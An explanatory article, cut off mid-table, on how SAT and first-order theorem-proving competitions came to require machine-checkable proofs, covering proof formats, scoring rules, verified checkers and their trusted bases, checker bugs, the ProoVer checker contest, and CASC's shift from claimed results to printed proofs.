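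The organisers next required proofs from everyone in the Main track, the contest for solvers that run sequentially. The SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020) announces that "this year" the organisers will require certificates from all Main track participants. This doesn't show that the rule was new in 2020, because the same sentence appears on another edition's *Certified UNSAT* page, and the organisers evidently copied it from one year to another.

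The SAT Competition most likely made proofs compulsory in 2016. *Certifying Incremental SAT Solving* (Fazekas, Pollitt and colleagues, 2024) gives that date, and it fits the contest's calendar in *Proceedings of SAT Competition 2023* (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, 2023). The 2014 competition still had certified tracks, and in 2015 there was a SAT Race, which belongs to a separate series of events, so the next full competition was in 2016.

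By 2020, the organisers had stopped accepting resolution proofs altogether, because no recent participant had shown any interest in them.

### A choice of checkers

A contest with one proof format favours the techniques that the format handles well. In 2023 the organisers invited researchers to submit proof checkers as well as solvers and problems. They chose four checkers, and each solver's developers could pick which one to use. The submissions included VeriPB, which handles symmetry breaking and parity reasoning better than DRAT does.

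The 2026 contest offered the checkers DPR, GRAT and VeriPB. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* also lists a checker for substitution redundancy (SR), another proof system that can handle symmetry. Solvers still have to write a proof, but their developers have more proof formats to choose from.

This choice matters because a checker can reject a proof even when the solver's answer is right. In 2023, proof checking failed for a solver from Armin Biere's group because of a technique called pure literal elimination. A literal is pure if its negation does not appear in the formula. A solver can set a pure literal to true without making a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. It can ignore learned clauses when testing whether a literal is pure, because the formula already implies them. A DRAT checker treats learned clauses like any others, so the step can fail if a remaining learned clause contains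 the negation. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2024) describe their implementation as provably correct, but they turned it off for the 2024 contest because it was not compatible with DRAT.

### How the 2026 rules treat an answer

Under the SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* for 2026, the organisers disqualify a solver if it gives a wrong answer or a wrong certificate. A wrong certificate for "satisfiable" is an assignment that does not satisfy the formula, and one for "unsatisfiable" is a proof that the developers' chosen checker finds incorrect. A disqualified solver cannot win any award, and the results page marks it as disqualified.

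The rule's scope has varied. The 2024 rules also covered incorrect proofs, but the summary in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists only incorrect assignments and "unsatisfiable" answers on problems known to be satisfiable. This narrower wording would spare a solver like the one from Biere's group, which reasoned correctly but wrote a faulty proof. It also gives developers less reason to test their proof output.

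In 2024 and 2025, the organisers treated a proof that took too long to check as a lesser failure and counted the problem as "not solved". In 2025, checking could take up to 45,000 seconds, nine times the limit for solving. The 2026 participation requirements do not mention checking timeouts.

The effect on the ranking depends on the scoring method, PAR-2 (penalised average runtime). A solved problem counts as the number of seconds the solver took, and an unsolved problem counts as twice the time limit, or 10,000 seconds under the Main track's 5,000-second limit. The lowest score wins. The SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* describes the score as a sum and the 2025 call for entries describes it as an average, but both produce the same ranking when all solvers run on the same problems.

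Here is an example with two solvers and four problems:

| Problem | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 300 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 10,000 (no answer) |
| Average (PAR-2) | 1,250 | 2,650 |

Solver A wins, although it is slower on every problem that both solve. If A had answered "unsatisfiable" on problem 2 and the checker had run out of time on the proof, A's time for that problem would count as 10,000 seconds instead of 1,000. Its average would rise to 3,500, and B would win.

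Under these rules, an answer that nobody can check in time scores the same as no answer. A wrong proof can get the solver disqualified from the whole contest. If a solver's result may be wrong, its developer does better to have it report "unknown" than to risk a false "unsatisfiable".

Checking time does not count towards the score unless it exceeds the limit. This favours solvers that write proofs quickly and leave more work to the checker. Biere, Faller and colleagues (2025) report that, of their own two solvers, CaDiCaL writes LRAT proofs, while Kissat writes DRUP proofs, which are easier to produce and more compact but much slower to check. The organisers of the 2025 contest asked whether there should be a track that combines solving and checking time.

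Checking can also fail for lack of memory. When the Main track moved to a new cluster in 2025, the available memory fell from 128 GB to 30 GB. Several runs crashed when they tried to use 20 GB, some while checking large proofs. The organisers considered using smaller problems or finding more memory. Proof files have also kept growing. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that the largest certificates at recent contests were starting to reach a terabyte, ten times the 2013 limit.

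Timeouts have been a more common problem than false proofs. *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024) reports no wrong certificates. The checker GRAT ran out of time on two proofs, DPR on 17 and VeriPB on 25. These counts do not show which checker was best, because each checked proofs from different solvers.

### Solvers that do not have to write proofs

Developers whose techniques have no proof support can enter the Experimental Track. To win an award there, a solver must "outperform any of the top three solvers of the Main track". This could mean one of the three or all of them, but either way, beating the other Experimental Track entrants is not enough.

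An earlier exemption, the No-Limits track, had seven entries in 2024, compared with 14 in the Main track. Heule and colleagues noted that some of the seven had open source code and produced correct proofs, and asked why these solvers needed an exemption. The Experimental Track is meant more narrowly for techniques that do not yet support certificates.

The Parallel Track is a much larger exception. Its solvers run on many processor cores. They must supply an assignment when they answer "satisfiable", but they need no proof when they answer "unsatisfiable". The organisers still rely on comparing answers to catch a false "unsatisfiable". PalRUP, a proof format for solvers that run on many cores, appeared only in 2026.

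The solver with the most solved problems in 2026 therefore did not have to prove its "unsatisfiable" answers. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026), from the research group behind the parallel solver Mallob, gives these results:

| Track | Leading solver | Cores | Time limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
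| Cloud | mallob-quick | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

Mallob-quick solved 18 more problems than the runner-up in the Parallel Track and was the only solver to qualify in the Cloud Track. The difference between 276 and 300 does not measure how many fewer problems solvers solve when they must produce proofs, because the Main Track winner had one core and the Parallel Track winner had 32.

### What certainty cost Mallob

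Mallob's developers also entered a version that checks its own reasoning while it runs. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) calls this version Safe and the other Quick. Checkers follow the search and verify each step, and a separate program then confirms the checkers' fingerprint on the final result. This confirmation guards against unlikely accidents, such as a fault in the logging code that prints "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable formula.

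According to SAtRes, the checked version performed "significantly weaker overall" but offered extremely high confidence in its results. The announcement gives no score for it. Even with a score, the gap between the two versions would overstate the cost of checking, because they also search differently:

- **Quick** runs Kissat on most of its threads. It first tries several ways of simplifying the problem, including the symmetry breaker satsuma, and it uses Lingeling for cardinality reasoning and Gaussian elimination.
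- **Safe** uses CaDiCaL, because real-time checking needs proof steps with hints. It does without Quick's chain of simplifications.

Results from 2024 suggest that checking itself need not reduce a solver's performance much. Mallob ImpCheck, the checked version of Mallob, placed third in that year's Parallel Track with 345 problems solved, against 353 for the winner, Painless. On unsatisfiable problems, Mallob ImpCheck solved 177 and Painless 180. Mallob's unchecked version finished behind the checked one overall, although it did better on satisfiable problems. Much of the gap in 2026 probably came from fast techniques available to Quick but not to Safe.

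### Does the rule penalise good techniques?

The Mallob results point to an objection to compulsory proofs. If a technique is correct but no proof format can express it efficiently, the rule keeps it out of the main ranking. Developers may then neglect it, and the winner may not be the best solver available. Symmetry breaking is a good test of this objection because it can speed up solving enormously and its proofs were very hard to write.

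In 2013, the symmetry-breaking solver BreakIDGlucose won the mixed track for hard combinatorial problems. It solved 208 problems, the same number as the runner-up and six more than plain Glucose. It did not appear in the certified track. When the Main track began to require proofs, a solver like this had to leave out most of its symmetry breaking or compete elsewhere, at least until VeriPB's dominance rule appeared in 2022.

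Proofs could hold a solver back even when a suitable format existed. In the 2024 Main track, BreakID-Kissat, whose team included several of VeriPB's developers, came second on satisfiable problems, for which it needed no proof, but was well down the organisers' chart on unsatisfiable ones. VeriPB's 25 timeouts that year were all on different problems, which is consistent with a single solver writing proofs that took too long to check. If that solver was BreakID-Kissat, it lost credit for 25 answers that may all have been right. In 2025, an entry that combined satsuma with Kissat also finished in the lower part of the chart.

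In 2026, satsuma-iter+kissat won the Main track. *Simplify, Order, Break, Repeat* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes the new satsuma's method, which adds only clauses with one or two literals. These clauses let the solver simplify the formula, which can expose more symmetries, and satsuma then repeats the process. Using satsuma before CaDiCaL improved the PAR-2 score by 22 per cent on the 2025 contest problems. The method also clearly outperformed the more common one, which adds long ordering constraints, and its proofs were compact.

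Short clauses can make the proofs simpler too. In the earlier example of a rotation, where x takes the value of y, y that of z, and z that of x, the ordering constraint rules out the assignments 100, 101 and 110. The clauses (¬x ∨ y) and (¬x ∨ z) rule out the same three, and each has a fixed repair:

- An assignment that violates (¬x ∨ y) has x true and y false. One rotation gives x the value of y, so x becomes false and the clause holds.
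- An assignment that violates (¬x ∨ z) has x true and z false. Two rotations give x the value of z, so x becomes false and both clauses hold.

An SR proof can express this directly. Each new clause comes with a substitution, which replaces variables with other variables, their negations or fixed values. The checker confirms that the substitution turns any assignment satisfying the current formula but not the new clause into one satisfying both. This example needs no declared order and no argument about repeated repairs.

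The winner most likely wrote its proofs in SR. Satsuma's developers had already used SR for an earlier method that adds single-literal clauses, and Codel and Heule helped develop both the new method and the SR checker offered in the contest. However, satsuma can also write VeriPB proofs, which the contest accepted too.

The objection was therefore a good one for many years, at least for symmetry breaking. The rule kept this useful technique at a disadvantage until researchers found better proof systems, and 13 years passed between BreakIDGlucose's win and satsuma's. The 2026 result shows that the disadvantage need not be permanent, but it is weaker evidence about other techniques. Nobody can count the ideas that developers dropped because they saw no way to prove the results.

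### Why developers accepted the rule

The voluntary tracks had already offered RUP, a convenient format, but that alone did not change the contest. In 2013 the organisers added prizes and an official ranking. They also kept the mixed tracks open, which gave developers a few years to add proof output before the Main track required it.

Adding proof support took little work for most entrants because they did not build their solvers from scratch. In the 2025 Main track, 14 of the 22 solvers in the organisers' overall chart had Kissat or CaDiCaL in their names. Once the developers of a few popular solvers supported proofs, many other teams that modified those solvers already had most of the proof code they needed. The contest makes this reuse easy by requiring entrants to publish their source code. Changes that introduced new kinds of reasoning still needed their own proof code.

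Developers could also check in advance whether their proofs would pass. The 2013 organisers published the verifier, which entrants could compile and run on their solver's output, and held a testing phase on the contest machines. They received 310 code packages for 93 solvers, so a working entry took more than three attempts on average.

Some of the people who set the contest's rules also built its tools. Heule helped organise the 2013 contest, co-wrote the DRUP checker and entered his own solver. Codel and Heule were among the organisers in 2025, the year before the solver based on their symmetry-breaking method won. This overlap helped the contest adopt new proof methods quickly but also created a conflict of interest. In 2013, organisers who competed had to publish a fingerprint of their code before submissions opened and could not help select problems for their own tracks. Public checkers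 also protect rivals, because anyone with the formula and the proof can repeat the check without relying on the organisers.

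## How do we know the proof checker is right?

A proof checker is also a program, and a mistake in it could let a false proof pass. To rule this out, researchers prove the checker correct in a proof assistant such as Coq, ACL2, Isabelle, HOL4 or Lean. A checker with such a proof is called a verified checker. People use proof assistants to write mathematical proofs, including proofs about programs, and the proof assistant checks every step. In Coq, Isabelle, HOL4 and Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this checking, whereas users of ACL2 have to trust the whole prover.

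Fast checkers such as drat-trim, the usual checker for DRAT proofs, are hard to verify because their search and backward checking require complicated code. Developers usually leave the fast program unverified and have a second, much simpler program check its output.

### Two stages

Cruz-Filipe and colleagues set up a chain of three programs in 2016. The solver writes a DRAT proof. An extended version of drat-trim works out the missing derivations and writes a new proof in LRAT, with hints. A small verified checker then reads the original formula and the LRAT proof, and its answer alone determines whether the proof is accepted.

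Mistakes in drat-trim cannot make a false result pass, though they can leave a true one unconfirmed. The first proof step for the earlier four-clause formula derives x with the hints 1 and 2. Suppose drat-trim wrote 1 and 3 instead. The verified checker would assume that x is false and get y from clause 1, (x ∨ y). Clause 3, (¬x ∨ y), would then be true when it should be false, so the checker would reject the proof.

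Cruz-Filipe and colleagues point out that drat-trim might also turn an incorrect proof into a correct one. This does no harm, because the new proof still shows that the formula is unsatisfiable, even though the solver's reasoning was wrong.

The checker's correctness theorem, proved in Coq, is that for every formula F and every proof P, if the checker accepts P as a proof for F, then F is unsatisfiable. This holds even when P is the output of a buggy solver, a damaged file or a deliberate forgery.

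The guarantee holds only if the checker accepts nothing about the formula from the earlier programs without checking it. An older format, GRIT, copied the formula's clauses into the proof file, so a checker had to confirm that each copy occurred in the original. LRAT leaves the copies out. A RAT step is valid only if a condition holds for every clause that contains the negated pivot. The hints list these clauses, but if one were missing, an invalid step could look valid. The Coq checker therefore goes through the whole formula itself.

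*Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) tested this principle on a tool that turns LRAT proofs into Lean theorems. The tool can split a long proof into pieces and store the checker's state between them. Szeider introduced ten faults into one split proof, for example by changing a hint, swapping two pieces or altering a stored state, and three more into a proof while the tool was reading it. All 13 faults made the check fail, and none produced a theorem.

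### What each theorem covers

The trusted base of a result is everything that must be correct for the result to be true. With a verified checker, the solver and the program that adds hints are no longer part of it, but other software is. A correctness proof often concerns a program written in the proof assistant's own language, whereas the computer runs machine code that a compiler has produced from it. A bug in the compiler could make the machine code accept proofs that the original program would reject. The main verified checkers close this gap to different degrees:

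| Checker | Proofs it checks | Proof assistant | Level at which the checker is proved correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL2 checker of Cruz-Filipe and colleagues | LRAT | ACL2 | Program in ACL2's own language |
| GRAT | GRAT, a format similar to LRAT | Isabelle | Program from which Isabelle generates code |
| lrat_isa | LRAT without RAT steps | Isabelle | LLVM code, an intermediate stage before machine code |
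| cake_lpr | LRAT and an extension of it | HOL4 | Machine code |
| CakePB | VeriPB | HOL4 | Machine code |
| Lean's built-in checker | LRAT | Lean | Program in Lean |

All six theorems share a core guarantee that if the checker accepts a proof of unsatisfiability, the formula has no solution. They differ in what they take as the formula. Lammich's theorem for GRAT takes it to be a sequence of integers, so a parser that misread the input file could still cause a false result. The theorem for cake_lpr covers the process from the text of the file to the message that the machine code prints. CakePB's theorem also covers optimisation problems, for which an accepted proof establishes bounds on the best possible value.

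Even with cake_lpr, people have to trust the HOL4 kernel, the hardware and the mathematical description of how the processor behaves. Kernels can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other proof assistants in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by writing a verified checker for Lean proofs.

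A theorem that reaches further down does not necessarily mean a slower checker. Szeider ran several checkers on the same LRAT proofs on one machine:

| Checker | Verified? | 276 MB proof: processor time | 276 MB proof: memory | 58.7 GB proof: processor time | 58.7 GB proof: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | Yes | 0.7 s | 0.03 GB | not given | not given |
| lrat-check | No | 2.8 s | 0.04 GB | 631 s | 0.6 GB |
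| cake_lpr | Yes | 8.3 s | 8.9 GB | 2,560 s | 12.9 GB |
| Lean's checker in Szeider's tool | Yes | 13.1 s | 1.6 GB | 3,110 s | 4.9 GB |

The verified checker lrat_isa was the fastest on the smaller proof, although it had the advantage of reading a more compact binary version of the file. The test did not include GRAT or the ACL2 checker. In 2017, Lammich reported that the complete GRAT chain, including the verified stage, was more than twice as fast as drat-trim.

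Verified checkers also exist for solvers that run on many processors. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) reports that Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues built ImpCake, a verified checker that follows such a solver as it runs. Running time was less than 20 per cent longer than with unverified checking of the same kind.

In *Verified QBF Solving in Isabelle/HOL*, Bergström and Weber proved a solver itself correct, an approach Wetzler had argued against for SAT. Their solver for quantified formulas needs no certificate, which is useful because certificates for these formulas can be extremely long. But it is slower than the unverified solver CAQE, and they offer it as a trustworthy baseline rather than a competitor.

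### False proofs that passed

Unverified checkers remain in wide use. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, compared three of them with newly built verified checkers and found that each accepted a "proof" that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable:

| Checker | Formula | A solution | False proof | The checker's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) | x₂ true | Empty clause with no hints | Did not insist that the hints lead to a conflict |
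| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | (x₁ ∨ ¬x₁) ∧ (¬x₁) | x₁ false | Empty clause with hints 1 and 2 | Used clause 1 as if it forced a value, although it is always true |
| drat-trim | (x₈) ∧ (¬x₁₀) | x₈ true, x₁₀ false | Empty clause | Misread the number of a variable |

The drat-trim error came from a formula file that wrote ¬x₁₀ as "-010". Like some programming languages, drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as base eight, so it read 010 as 8. This turned the formula into (x₈) ∧ (¬x₈), which really is unsatisfiable. The bug is unlikely to matter in a contest because the organisers write the formulas and have no reason to add the zero. In a two-stage chain, it could not cause a false result because the verified checker reads the formula independently.

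The lrat-check bug is more worrying because the solver controls the proof. lrat-check could confirm the answer of a solver that stopped too early and simply wrote down the empty clause. Philipp's tests produced 229 cases of this kind. Someone had already reported the bug and proposed a repair, and the developers had fixed the same error once before.

Philipp reported the bugs in drat-trim and lrat-trim to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Three days later, the maintainer of lrat-trim had confirmed its bug, which was no longer in the development version. No one had answered the drat-trim report.

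### Checkers that no human had reviewed

AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for Philipp's verified checkers. A human reviewed only the specifications, which define what a formula means and what a checker must guarantee. For each kind of proof, agents first wrote a checker in Isabelle. In most cases, other agents then wrote a faster one in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct.

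This greatly reduces what a person has to read. The Isabelle specification for LRAT is 26 lines long and its Rust counterpart is 276, while the fast checker is 7,677. The two LRAT checkers agreed on all 14,555 test cases, and neither accepted any of the roughly 3,200 that a checker must reject.

The fast LRAT checker was also about as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one thread. Philipp found it about twelve times as fast as lrat-check and eight times as fast as cake_lpr, although the cake_lpr comparison used only the smaller proofs. By these ratios, lrat-check seems slower than cake_lpr, but Szeider measured lrat-check as three to four times faster. Philipp calls the timings indicative because they came from one laptop that was also doing other work.

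Verus relies on the SMT solver z3, so a wrong answer from z3 could have made a faulty checker look correct. Philipp therefore had z3 write a certificate for each of its answers and ran the new checkers on the certificates. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus had used to verify the three fast checkers and 17 example programs. This took about as long as the original verification.

A good deal still remained in the trusted base:

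- the Isabelle kernel and the compilers
- the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic, and its standard library
- several programs that read input files
- the code that prints the verdict
- the specifications themselves

The code that prints the verdict is a few lines long and easy to overlook. In an early version, the agents had proved that the checking was correct, but not that the printed message matched the result. When Philipp's tests swapped the program's two possible endings, Verus still accepted the altered program, which printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The agents then extended the correctness proof to cover the choice of ending.

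Philipp also planted defects in the system to test its safeguards. The verified checkers rejected every false proof. The ordinary tools around them, which protect the specifications and enforce the rules for accepting new work, let defects through in six places. Philipp closed these gaps and the system passed a repeat of the test, but the repeat covered only the attacks the repairs were designed to stop.

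Using two checkers also gives less protection than it may seem to, because almost all the agents used the same model. Philipp acknowledges that the agents may share mistakes, particularly in the specifications. Contests that compare solvers with shared code have the same problem.

None of these theorems limits how often a checker may reject valid proofs, so a program that rejected everything would satisfy them all. Only tests on valid proofs can show that a checker accepts enough of them.

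### A contest for proof checkers

ProoVer, the first contest for proof checkers, tests whether they accept flawed proofs or reject valid ones. *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* (Sutcliffe, 2026) describes it as a companion to the 2026 theorem-proving contest. Each entrant received 100 proofs in first-order logic, 50 valid and 50 flawed, and had 30 seconds to check each one.

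The organisers made the flawed proofs by damaging valid ones. *The ProoVer Competition* (Cailler and Guilloud, 2025) lists methods such as removing an assumption, citing the wrong step or drawing a conclusion that does not follow. In one example, two steps depend on each other, so the argument is circular.

Another method is to put an error in a Skolemisation step, which replaces "there exists" with a name for the thing that exists. From "every number x has a larger number", a proof may derive "f(x) is larger than x", where f(x) is the larger number chosen for x. Replacing f(x) with a fixed number c gives a false statement, that c is larger than every number.

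Under the rules of ProoVer, a checker has to examine Skolemisation steps itself. It may pass ordinary deductions to a theorem prover, but only one step at a time and with only the formulas that the step cites. It may not have the prover settle the whole conjecture. Otherwise, a checker could accept a flawed proof just because the theorem is true. The rules leave some borderline cases open, and entrants have to decide what counts as an acceptable proof.

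The scoring of ProoVer punishes one kind of error far more than the other:

| Checker's answer | Proof is flawed | Proof is valid |
|---|---|---|
| "Flawed" | +2 | −1 |
| "Don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "Valid" | −10 | +1 |

On a test of 50 valid and 50 invalid proofs, a checker gains 1 point for each valid proof it accepts and 2 for each invalid proof it rejects. It loses 1 point for each valid proof it rejects and 10 for each invalid proof it accepts. A perfect checker scores 150, and one that accepts everything scores −450. A checker that rejects everything without reading the proofs still scores 50.

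The best answer to an uncertain case depends on the probability p that the proof is flawed. On average, the three answers earn:

- **"Valid":** (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p, which is positive if p is below 1/11
- **"Flawed":** 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive if p is above 1/3
- **"Don't know":** 0, which is the best choice if p is between 1/11 and 1/3

If p is 1/5, for example, the checker loses an average of 1.2 points by accepting the proof and 0.4 by rejecting it, so it should give up. It should accept a proof only if it puts the probability that the proof is valid at 91 per cent or higher.

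Cailler and Guilloud's 2025 proposal set the penalty for accepting a flawed proof at only −2, with a note to increase it or disqualify the checker. With that penalty, accepting a proof that has probability p of being flawed would have scored 1 − 3p on average. Accepting would have had a positive average score for p below 1/3 and rejecting for p above 1/3, so "don't know" would never have been the best answer. The higher penalty makes "don't know" the best answer for some values of p.

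The scoring still encourages some guessing, because entrants know that half the proofs are flawed. Suppose a checker accepts 30 valid proofs, rejects 30 flawed ones and runs out of time on 20 of each. If it answers "don't know" to those 40, it scores 90. If it calls them all flawed, it gains 40 points and loses 20, for a total of 110. Changing the penalty for rejecting a valid proof from −1 to −2 would remove this advantage, because guessing "flawed" would then gain nothing on average.

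The even mix also makes the contest different from ordinary use, where most proofs may well be valid. If only one proof in a thousand were flawed, a checker that accepted every proof without reading it would earn almost a full point per proof under the same scoring.

The Lean Kernel Arena, an ongoing comparison of checkers for Lean proofs, ranks checkers by how few invalid proofs they accept and counts wrongly rejected valid proofs only to break ties. This suits a field in which one accepted falsehood can ruin everything built on it, but it also means that a checker that rejected every proof would rank above any checker that accepted a single invalid one.

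TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) names GAPT, developed at the university, as the best proof checker. FORSYTE's *Vampire & VaLeaDate successfully participated in the CASC competition at FLoC2026* (2026) reports that VaLeaDate, another checker from the university, won an award for contributing the most valuable benchmarks. Neither announcement gives scores, so readers cannot tell from them how many flawed proofs the entrants accepted.

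### Valid proofs of the wrong problem

Even when the checker is correct and the proof is valid, people can draw a false conclusion from the result. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new SMT solver for verifying programs. SMT solvers read scripts in which users can add conditions and later withdraw them. Sundance ignored the commands to withdraw them.

One script required x = 1, withdrew this condition and then required x = 2. The remaining problem has the solution x = 2, but Sundance combined both conditions, answered "unsatisfiable" and wrote a proof. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted the proof, because no number equals both 1 and 2. To prevent such errors, Philipp's SMT checkers read the script directly and confirm that every condition used in the proof is still in force.

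The SAT Competition largely avoids this problem because the solver and the checker receive the same formula file. Outside the contest, somebody first has to translate a real question into a formula. Suppose a programmer encoding the Ramsey party problem mistakenly writes the clauses for groups of three guests instead of four. Six guests are enough to make that formula unsatisfiable, so a solver could produce a valid proof that the formula for 17 guests is unsatisfiable, and every verified checker would accept it. The programmer would then wrongly conclude that 17 guests always include four mutual acquaintances or four mutual strangers.

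One remedy is to verify the translation too. Szeider reports that Gocht and colleagues did this in 2024 for problems about finding one network inside another, with CakePB as the checker. Szeider did it in Lean for several mathematical problems, including the Ramsey number R(4) = 18. The translation into clauses is a Lean program, and a Lean proof shows that if the program's output for 18 guests is unsatisfiable, the claim about the party is true. The proof would fail if the translation used groups of three. The solver's certificates totalled 85.5 GB, and importing them into Lean took about half as much processor time as finding them.

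*PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) brings VeriPB proofs into Lean in a similar way. Both methods produce a Lean theorem that later proofs can use, whereas a separate checker only prints a verdict, which someone then has to connect to the original question.

Somebody still has to read the final statement and decide whether it expresses what they meant. Even a published standard can contain such mistakes. Philipp's agents found that one arithmetic operation's definition in the SMT-LIB standard has a misplaced bracket and cannot be parsed, and that another definition, taken literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. Philipp's specifications follow what the definitions were evidently meant to say, and no proof checker could have confirmed that judgement.

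## How did theorem-proving competitions come to rank systems by their proofs?

SAT solvers work in a simple logic, so a few proof formats can cover nearly all of their reasoning. Provers for first-order logic use a much wider range of methods, and their developers have never agreed on a single proof system. Their annual competition, CASC, has therefore handled proofs differently from the SAT Competition. When CASC began in 1996, a prover only had to report that it had found a proof. Provers now have to print the proof to win, and a panel of researchers decides whether it is acceptable.

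### Counting claims

Most of the strongest first-order provers use proof by contradiction to show that a conjecture follows from a list of axioms. They add the negation of the conjecture to the axioms, turn everything into clauses and derive new clauses until one is plainly false. Unlike the clauses in a SAT problem, these contain variables that can stand for anything. A clause about all humans covers any number of individuals, and the prover has to work out which of them matter. If the conjecture does not follow from the axioms, the search may never end.

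CASC takes most of its problems from the TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a library of more than 25,000 problems, and sorts them into divisions. The FOF division contains only conjectures that follow from their axioms (first-order theorems), and the FNT division contains only conjectures that don't (non-theorems). An answer alone is therefore worth very little, because a program that printed "theorem" for every file in the FOF division would always be right.

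The organisers guard against this by testing each prover before the contest. They give non-theorems to the provers in the theorem divisions and theorems to the provers in the non-theorem division. A developer whose prover reports a proof of a non-theorem has to fix the prover by a deadline or withdraw it.

The test catches frequent faults more reliably than rare ones. Sutcliffe and Urban report in *The CADE-25 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* that the organisers used 50 problems per category in 2015, more than in earlier years, and that no prover failed for the second year running. But a prover that wrongly "proves" 2 per cent of non-theorems has about a 36 per cent chance of passing a test with 50 of them (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Developers also keep changing their provers, so a pass one year is weak evidence about the next version.

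Reports published in 1999, 2000 and 2005 describe provers that were found to be unsound only after they had competed in CASC. The organisers now test provers on the whole TPTP library after the event. If they find one unsound before they publish the competition report, they disqualify it unless someone can show that the fault did not affect its results. A more lenient rule would be hard to apply, because in a division where "theorem" is always the correct answer, no one can tell from the answers alone which ones came from the fault.

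### From claims to proofs

The 2011 edition of CASC's rules, *The CADE ATP System Competition*, records the main change. Until then, the FOF division had one ranking for provers that printed proofs and another, which the organisers called "assurance", for provers that only claimed results. In 2011 the organisers kept only the proof ranking in FOF and only a ranking for models in the FNT division. A model describes a situation in which the axioms hold and the conjecture fails, much like a satisfying assignment for a SAT formula. Provers without proof output could still enter and appear in the results, but they could not win the trophy.

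Other divisions followed over the next decade or so:

| Contest | Proof or model needed to win | Claims still enough to win |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | First-order theorems and non-theorems | Higher-order logic, arithmetic, large theories, equations and two divisions for clauses |
| 2014 | First-order theorems and non-theorems | Higher-order logic, arithmetic, equations and one division for clauses |
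| 2015 | As in 2014, plus theorems in higher-order logic, arithmetic and large theories | Non-theorems in higher-order logic and arithmetic, and one division for clauses |
| 2024 | All divisions | None |

The 2015 results for higher-order logic, in which "for all" can also range over properties and functions, show how much the rule could matter. The division had 400 problems:

| Prover, in order of rank | Problems solved | Proofs printed |
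|---|---|---|
| Satallax 2.8 | 271 | 268 |
| LEO-II 1.6.2 | 195 | 191 |
| Satallax-MaLeS 1.3 | 285 | 0 |
| Isabelle 2015 | 267 | 0 |

Satallax-MaLeS had won the year before, when claims were enough. It solved the most problems again and came third.

Developers seem to have adapted quickly. Sutcliffe and Urban report that Satallax 2.8 differed from the previous version only in its proof output. In the arithmetic division, the 2014 winner, CVC4 1.4, printed no proofs and dropped to last place. Its successor, CVC4 1.5, entered the same contest, printed a proof for each of the 163 problems it solved, and came second. The change had little effect on provers that already had proof output. Vampire 4.0 solved 380 first-order problems and printed proofs for 374, missing the other six because of a bug. An older version failed to print three proofs, at least some of them because they were too large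 to print in time.

One division later accepted far less than a full proof. *The CADE ATP System Competition* for 2024 allows a single step from the axioms to the conjecture for problems generated by Sledgehammer, a tool that passes questions from the proof assistant Isabelle to automatic provers. This suits Isabelle's users, who mainly need to know which axioms to use, because Isabelle then looks for its own proof.

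### The 2026 rules

In 2014 and 2024, the organisers only encouraged entrants to write proofs in the TPTP format. By the 2026 contest, CASC-J13, the format was compulsory. Each line of a TPTP proof names a formula and records where it came from. For a formula taken from the problem file, the line refers back to that file. For a derived formula, it gives the rule that produced the formula, the earlier formulas used (its "parents") and its logical relationship to them.

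Before the contest, developers submit sample proofs of assigned problems and explain anything that is not obvious. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* (2026) names a panel of three non-competing researchers who decide whether the solutions are acceptable. Developers can test their proofs beforehand with GDV, a free online proof checker. Not all of them sound confident that their proofs can be verified. In the proceedings by Sutcliffe, the contest's organiser, the entry for the prover Drodi describes its output as "a (hopefully) verifiable proof in TPTP format".

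The organisers check solutions again after the contest. Under the 2011, 2014 and 2024 rules, the panel examined the winners' proofs and disqualified any system whose proofs were clearly worse than its samples. CASC's *The CADE ATP System Competition* for 2026 has a milder rule. If a solution is found unacceptable before the report comes out, the organisers revise the ranking, which presumably means the prover loses credit for that problem. Unsoundness still leads to disqualification.

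The ranking can stay open for a long time. The report on the 2025 contest, *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition* (Sutcliffe, 2026), appeared in July 2026. FORSYTE, which helps develop the prover Vampire, announced within days of the latest contest that Vampire had won every theorem-proving category. But if the final report on that contest takes as long as the previous one, it will not appear until mid-2027.

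### What a structural check catches and misses

CASC uses GDV to check the structure of proofs, meaning how the lines fit together. A small problem from the format's documentation, TPTP's *TPTP Format for Derivations*, shows how this works. The conjecture is that some human other than John is created equal to John. Here is a simplified proof:

| Line | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any two humans are created equal | Axiom |
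| 2 | Some human got an A | Axiom |
| 3 | John is human | Axiom |
| 4 | John got an F | Axiom |
| 5 | A and F are different grades | Axiom |
| 6 | Some human other than John is created equal to John | Conjecture |
| 7 | No human other than John is created equal to John | Negation of 6 |
| 8 | s is human and got an A | 2, with s as a new name |
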